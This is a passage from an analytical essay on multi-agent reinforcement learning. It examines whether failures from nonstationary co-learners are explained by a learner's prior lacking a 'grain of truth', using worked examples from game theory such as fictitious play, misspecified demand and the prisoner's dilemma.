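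The interpretation has limits. Neither belief explains why a learner would choose a random action 5% of the time, as many Q-learners do. In games with several states, Q-learning also uses its own estimates of later values as if they were data, so the prior only loosely describes its behavior.

### Missing from the prior, but close to something in it

Zero prior probability is also too strict a criterion. The matcher with $a = b = 1$ has a uniform prior over all values of $q$ between 0 and 1. This prior gives zero probability to each exact value, including $q = 1$, which describes an opponent that always shows heads. Strictly speaking, the matcher has no grain of truth about this opponent, but it still learns to predict the opponent's play. After 1,000 heads, it expects another with a probability of about 99.9%.

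Measured as in the previous section, the total prediction error after 1,000 rounds against an opponent that always shows heads is $\ln 1001$, or about 6.9, and it grows ever more slowly. Against an opponent that alternates between heads and tails, it is about 696 and keeps growing by about 0.69 per round. The prior gives both opponents zero probability, but it contains strategies very close to "always heads" and none that comes close to predicting alternation.

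Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, developed an equilibrium concept for players whose models may all be wrong. Two conditions define it:

- Each player's strategy is optimal given its belief.
- Each player's belief puts all its weight on the models that come closest to the truth, given what the players are actually doing. Esponda and Pouzo measure closeness with a weighted Kullback–Leibler divergence.

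A Berk–Nash equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium if the players' models include the truth and only one model fits the data. In the learning version, each player believes that its environment is stationary and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if the players' behavior converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the concept to environments whose state changes. In one of its examples, a monopolist wrongly believes that demand is not dynamic, which is much like an independent learner's mistake.

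This work supports the idea that a learner can be usefully described by the set of models it considers. It helps less with learners whose behavior never converges, because the main theorem applies only when behavior does. Esponda and Pouzo acknowledge that an environment with several agents need not be stationary, and they set aside players who consider how their actions affect others' future play.

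### When a co-learner fits the stationary model

A co-learner makes the assumption of stationarity false only while its policy is changing. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) calls a game "correctly specified given" a set of strategies if each player has a model that matches what those strategies produce. By this definition, a player's set of stationary models excludes the truth while an opponent is still adapting but may include it once everyone's policy has settled.

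A learner can also lack a grain of truth even when nothing in its environment changes. Suppose a seller can charge 1 or 2, and average sales at price $p$ are $14 - 5p$. The seller wrongly assumes that raising the price by 1 loses four sales, and is unsure only whether the formula is $14 - 4p$ or $11 - 4p$.

| Price | Actual average sales | Sales predicted by $14 - 4p$ | Sales predicted by $11 - 4p$ |
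|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

The seller would earn more by charging 2 if $14 - 4p$ were correct, and by charging 1 if $11 - 4p$ were. When it charges 1, it sells about 9 units, which is closer to the 10 expected under $14 - 4p$ than to the 7 expected under $11 - 4p$. Evidence for $14 - 4p$ therefore builds up until the seller raises its price to 2. It then sells about 4 units, which is closer to the 3 expected under $11 - 4p$ than to the 6 expected under $14 - 4p$, so the evidence gradually shifts back, the seller lowers its price, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. If it spends half its time at each price, it earns an average of 8.5 per round, while always charging 1 would earn 9.

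The seller's prices cycle much as two Q-learners' strategies do in matching pennies, even though its customers never learn or change. Esponda and Pouzo credit Nyarko (1991) with showing that such a monopolist may have no steady price. A missing grain of truth can therefore arise in a stationary environment, so nonstationarity is at most one case of it.

### Does the exclusion cause the failure?

If excluding the co-learner explains why learning fails, learners that exclude it should do badly and learners that include it should do well. The known cases do not follow this pattern:

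| | Learning goes well | Learning goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs include the co-learner | Bayesian players who know the game and choose optimally | Players with dogmatic priors; some agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead |
| Beliefs exclude the co-learner | Fictitious play in a coordination game; policy gradient in potential games | Fictitious play and Q-learning in matching pennies |

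#### The same learner in two games

Garrido-Merchán ran fictitious play for 20,000 rounds in two games. In the coordination game, both players receive 3 if both choose the first action, 1 if both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. Each player prefers the first action if it believes the other will choose that action with probability above 25%. Both began with a belief of 49%, so they chose the first action in every round.

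In matching pennies, each player's overall frequency of heads approached one half, reaching 50.25% after 20,000 rounds. But the players kept alternating between longer and longer runs of heads and tails. An opponent that knew a player's next move could have won any round.

The players in both games used the same learning rule and assumed that the other player's behavior was fixed, so ruling out a learning opponent cannot by itself explain why only one pair settled. The games differ in whether one player's adaptation gives the other a reason to change. This coordination game is a potential game, and in potential games the beliefs of players using fictitious play always converge to the set of Nash equilibria.

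A defender could answer that the exclusion did no harm in the coordination game because "always the first action" is very close to something in the prior. This is reasonable, but it changes the explanation, because failure now requires both a game in which players keep changing their strategies and a model that cannot track those changes. Policy gradient methods in potential games are harder to explain this way, since each agent's environment changes throughout learning. They succeed because every agent's update raises the same potential function, regardless of what the agents can represent.

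In matching pennies, the exclusion clearly does hurt the players. Fictitious play almost always chooses a definite action, so a matcher that included it among its hypotheses could learn to predict a mismatcher that uses it and win nearly every round. The mismatcher would lose those rounds because its model leaves out an opponent that can predict it. The two players cannot both have this advantage at once.

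#### Poor results with a grain of truth

A dogmatic prior can keep a player from ever trying a better action, even if the prior includes the truth. Meulemans and colleagues generalized this result to unknown environments, proving that for any environment and any deterministic policy, some dogmatic belief makes that policy the agent's best response. They warn that the problem could be worse for agents that predict their own actions, because such an agent may take departing from its policy as evidence that it is in a low-reward universe.

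Limited planning can also cause failure. Meulemans and colleagues constructed a case in which an agent has a grain of truth but never comes to act optimally under its own beliefs, because it always plans the same number of steps ahead. In both cases the agent's predictions become accurate for the actions it takes, and the failure comes from too little exploration or too little planning.

Their third case concerns two identical agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each gives this possibility a prior probability of $\alpha$ and otherwise assumes that the other's strategy is an independent draw from a common distribution. Suppose that each agent receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 3 and a lone cooperator 0. An agent then prefers to cooperate if it thinks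 the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, each agent's belief that the other is a copy has risen to

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1 - \alpha)\, m_k}$$

where $m_k$ is the probability that a randomly drawn strategy would have defected in all $k$ rounds against a defector. Suppose that 20% of the strategies, by prior weight, would defect forever, so that $m_k$ falls toward 0.2. If $\alpha$ is 25%, the agents start by defecting, but their belief eventually passes 50% and they cooperate from then on. If $\alpha$ is 10%, the belief never rises above about 36% and they defect forever.

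Both pairs have a grain of truth and learn to predict what happens, but one pair eventually earns twice as much per round as the other. This is weaker evidence against the argument than the dogmatic prior is, because mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The defecting agents have failed only in the sense that they could have earned more by cooperating.

#### How much a small grain helps

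Having a grain of truth may also make little difference in a training run of realistic length. The limit on total prediction error is $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the truth. If the prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every bit needed to describe it, the limit for a co-learner that takes 1,000 bits to describe is about 693. The matcher's total error against the alternating opponent, which its prior excluded, was about the same after 1,000 rounds. For a neural network that takes a million bits to describe, the limit is about 693,000. Actual errors may be much smaller, especially if simpler hypotheses predict nearly as well, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

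If Meulemans and colleagues are right that practical systems will violate the grain-of-truth condition, the deep reinforcement learning agents that coordinated well probably violated it, as did those that failed. In that case, the strict condition cannot explain why their results differed. How badly each agent's model fitted its co-learners might explain it, but that would be a different and more modest explanation.

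### What the remedies change

Garrido-Merchán sorts the responses to nonstationarity into three groups: giving the critic every agent's actions, modeling the other agents explicitly and treating their parameters as part of the state, and aiming to limit regret instead of converging to a fixed target. Explicit modeling, which FURTHER uses, fits the claim that remedies work by representing the other agents.

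A centralized critic is a less clear case. It can represent what the other agents' actions lead to, but it receives no hypothesis about how those agents will respond to what the learner does. Garrido-Merchán distinguishes three effects of nonstationarity:

- The values the learner is approaching keep moving.
- The replay buffer contains data from joint policies that no longer exist.
- The value the learner estimates is an average over a changing mix of opponents.

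Garrido-Merchán thinks that conditioning the critic on the joint action addresses only the averaging. This is slightly too harsh, because experience stored with joint actions still correctly records their immediate consequences. But even an accurate centralized critic does not change each actor's average update.

A fingerprint slightly extends the learner's model by letting the network learn different values for different stages of training, but it does not explain why the values changed. The network has no data for stages later than those in the buffer, and the fingerprint contains no information about what the co-learners would have done if the learner had acted differently.

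Slower learning makes the other agents more nearly stationary without changing the learner's model. The assumption of stationarity is nearly true if a co-learner changes its policy slowly, and exactly true during an exploration phase in which the co-learner keeps one policy. But small steps do not always make the agents converge, as the outward drift of gradient ascent in matching pennies showed. Garrido-Merchán gives a similar game in which one player chooses $x$ and earns $xy$, while the other chooses $y$ and earns $-xy$. With a step size of 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of about 2.7 over 200 updates.

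A look-ahead correction called extragradient reverses this growth:

1. Both players take a trial step along their gradients.
2. Each calculates its gradient at the position they have reached together.
3. Both return to where they started and use these new gradients to take the real step.

In the same game, 200 corrected updates reduce the distance to about 37% of its original size. A variant called optimistic gradient ascent avoids the trial step by replacing the current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$. In effect, the player assumes that its gradient will change again by as much as it just did. One could call this a very simple form of prospective learning, but the player only extrapolates its own gradient and has no hypothesis about the other player, including whether one exists.

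Methods that limit regret, such as the bandit algorithms in V-learning, do not need a hypothesis about the other agents either. Lenient and hysteretic learners assume only that their partners' early mistakes are temporary.

More of these methods fit the weaker claim that a remedy can reduce the mismatch between a learner's model and its co-learners, either by extending the model or by making the co-learners easier to predict. The claim covers explicit modeling, exploration phases and learning at different speeds. It still does not cover regret limits, and it covers policy gradient in potential games only if one ignores how the proof works.

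### One failure or two?

Garrido-Merchán lists twelve ways in which attempts to treat a game as a single-agent problem fail. The list puts nonstationarity first and has a separate entry for "hypothesis class excludes the truth", which Garrido-Merchán describes as a failure that more data cannot correct.

The separate entry is about value factorization in teams, not beliefs about co-learners. Suppose two agents each choose between two actions and share a reward of 8 if their actions match and −8 if they do not. If we approximate this reward by adding a separate value for each agent's action, the best fit is 0 for every pair of actions, which is always off by 8. More data does not help, because no such sum can represent the rewards. Garrido-Merchán is therefore not rejecting the idea that nonstationarity is a missing grain of truth, and describes nonstationarity in similar terms, as a failure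 of the modeling assumption.

The classification does suggest freezing the other agents as a useful test. An independent Q-learner can then learn a best response, but the factorized values remain wrong because their error doesn't depend on any agent's learning.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between two difficulties in modeling opponents. One is policy drift, where past data does not come from a stable set of policies. The other is recursive reasoning, where each agent has to model what the others believe about it. The grain-of-truth problem in game theory is mainly about recursive reasoning. A co-learner that follows a simple rule and never models anyone causes drift without recursion, and a sufficiently rich model could include its rule without a reflective oracle.

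Nonstationarity and a missing grain of truth can also occur separately. The seller with the wrong demand formula lacks a grain of truth in a stationary environment. Bayesian players with a grain of truth face opponents whose behavior keeps changing, and still learn to predict them. It remains plausible that a learner's predictions of a changing co-learner stay inaccurate when nothing in the learner's model comes close to describing how the co-learner changes. Depending on the game, inaccurate prediction can lead to cycling, a poor equilibrium or no harm.

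### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A direct test would vary what a learner can represent while keeping its information, exploration and planning the same. One version of the learner would have the co-learner's update rule among its hypotheses, and the other would not. Each version would face the live co-learner in some runs and a recording of the co-learner's policies from an earlier run in others. The recording changes over time but does not respond to the learner, so comparing live and recorded runs would separate the effect of change from the effect of the co-learner's responses to the learner.

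The experiment would need at least one game like matching pennies and one potential game, and would have to measure prediction error separately from reward. If the missing hypothesis causes the loss in matching pennies, adding it should remove most of that loss. If the learner predicts well and still earns little, something else is causing the loss.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) comes close to this test but does not carry it out. It applies Kalai and Lehrer's approach to agents built on language models. Under conditions it describes as mild, it proves that agents reach Nash equilibrium play along the path the game actually takes if they update their beliefs about opponents' strategies by Bayes' rule and learn to best-respond. The agents need no additional training or coordination. Like Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, the result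 covers only adequate beliefs, so it cannot show how much harm inadequate ones cause.

Lin and colleagues represent each policy as readable source code, so agents do not need to infer each other's current policies. They do this because a neural network's parameters are very hard for another agent to interpret, a problem they call a "representational bottleneck". A language model reads the opponents' code, writes a program that responds to it, and revises the program using the rewards it earns and tests of whether it runs correctly. The method solved several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task.

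At each step, however, the language model responds to code that is held fixed. The agent knows what its opponents will do now but not how they will rewrite their programs next. Two players in matching pennies could still cycle if each kept rewriting a simple program to beat the other's latest version. Success in coordination games is also weak evidence about why nonstationarity does harm, since fictitious play can converge in such games without seeing anyone's policy.

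The closest experiment so far is in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026). Learning agents played the prisoner's dilemma in episodes of 100 rounds, half against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learning agents could see the history of the episode but were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

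Weis and colleagues tested two learning methods. One was an independent actor-critic, and the other trained a model to predict actions, observations and rewards, then used its predictions to improve the policy. With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate. They learned to defect if they trained only against another learner, or if they were told at the start of each episode either the fixed opponent's five probabilities or that the opponent was a learner.

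Further experiments with the predictive agents suggest why:

1. Agents trained against many fixed strategies learned to work out which one they were facing and adapt to it within an episode.
2. A new agent trained against one of these adaptive agents learned to extort it, steering it into cooperating on unfair terms.
3. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation.

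An agent that already knows what it is facing has less need to adapt during the episode, which leaves its opponent less to influence.

This result does not clearly contradict the idea that representing the other agents is the remedy, even though agents with more information about their opponents earned less. The information was complete only for fixed opponents. For a learning opponent, the agents received only a label, with no information about its current policy or how it would change. Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the informed agents may have learned accurate beliefs and still reached a worse outcome. The comparison with agents trained only against another learner is also confounded, because that version left out the initial training on fixed strategies.

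Weis and colleagues showed that the need to infer an opponent's strategy can change which outcome learners reach. To test whether a missing hypothesis causes the failures of independent learning, a researcher would have to give some agents an accurate model of how their opponents learn, then compare their predictions and rewards with those of agents that lack the model.
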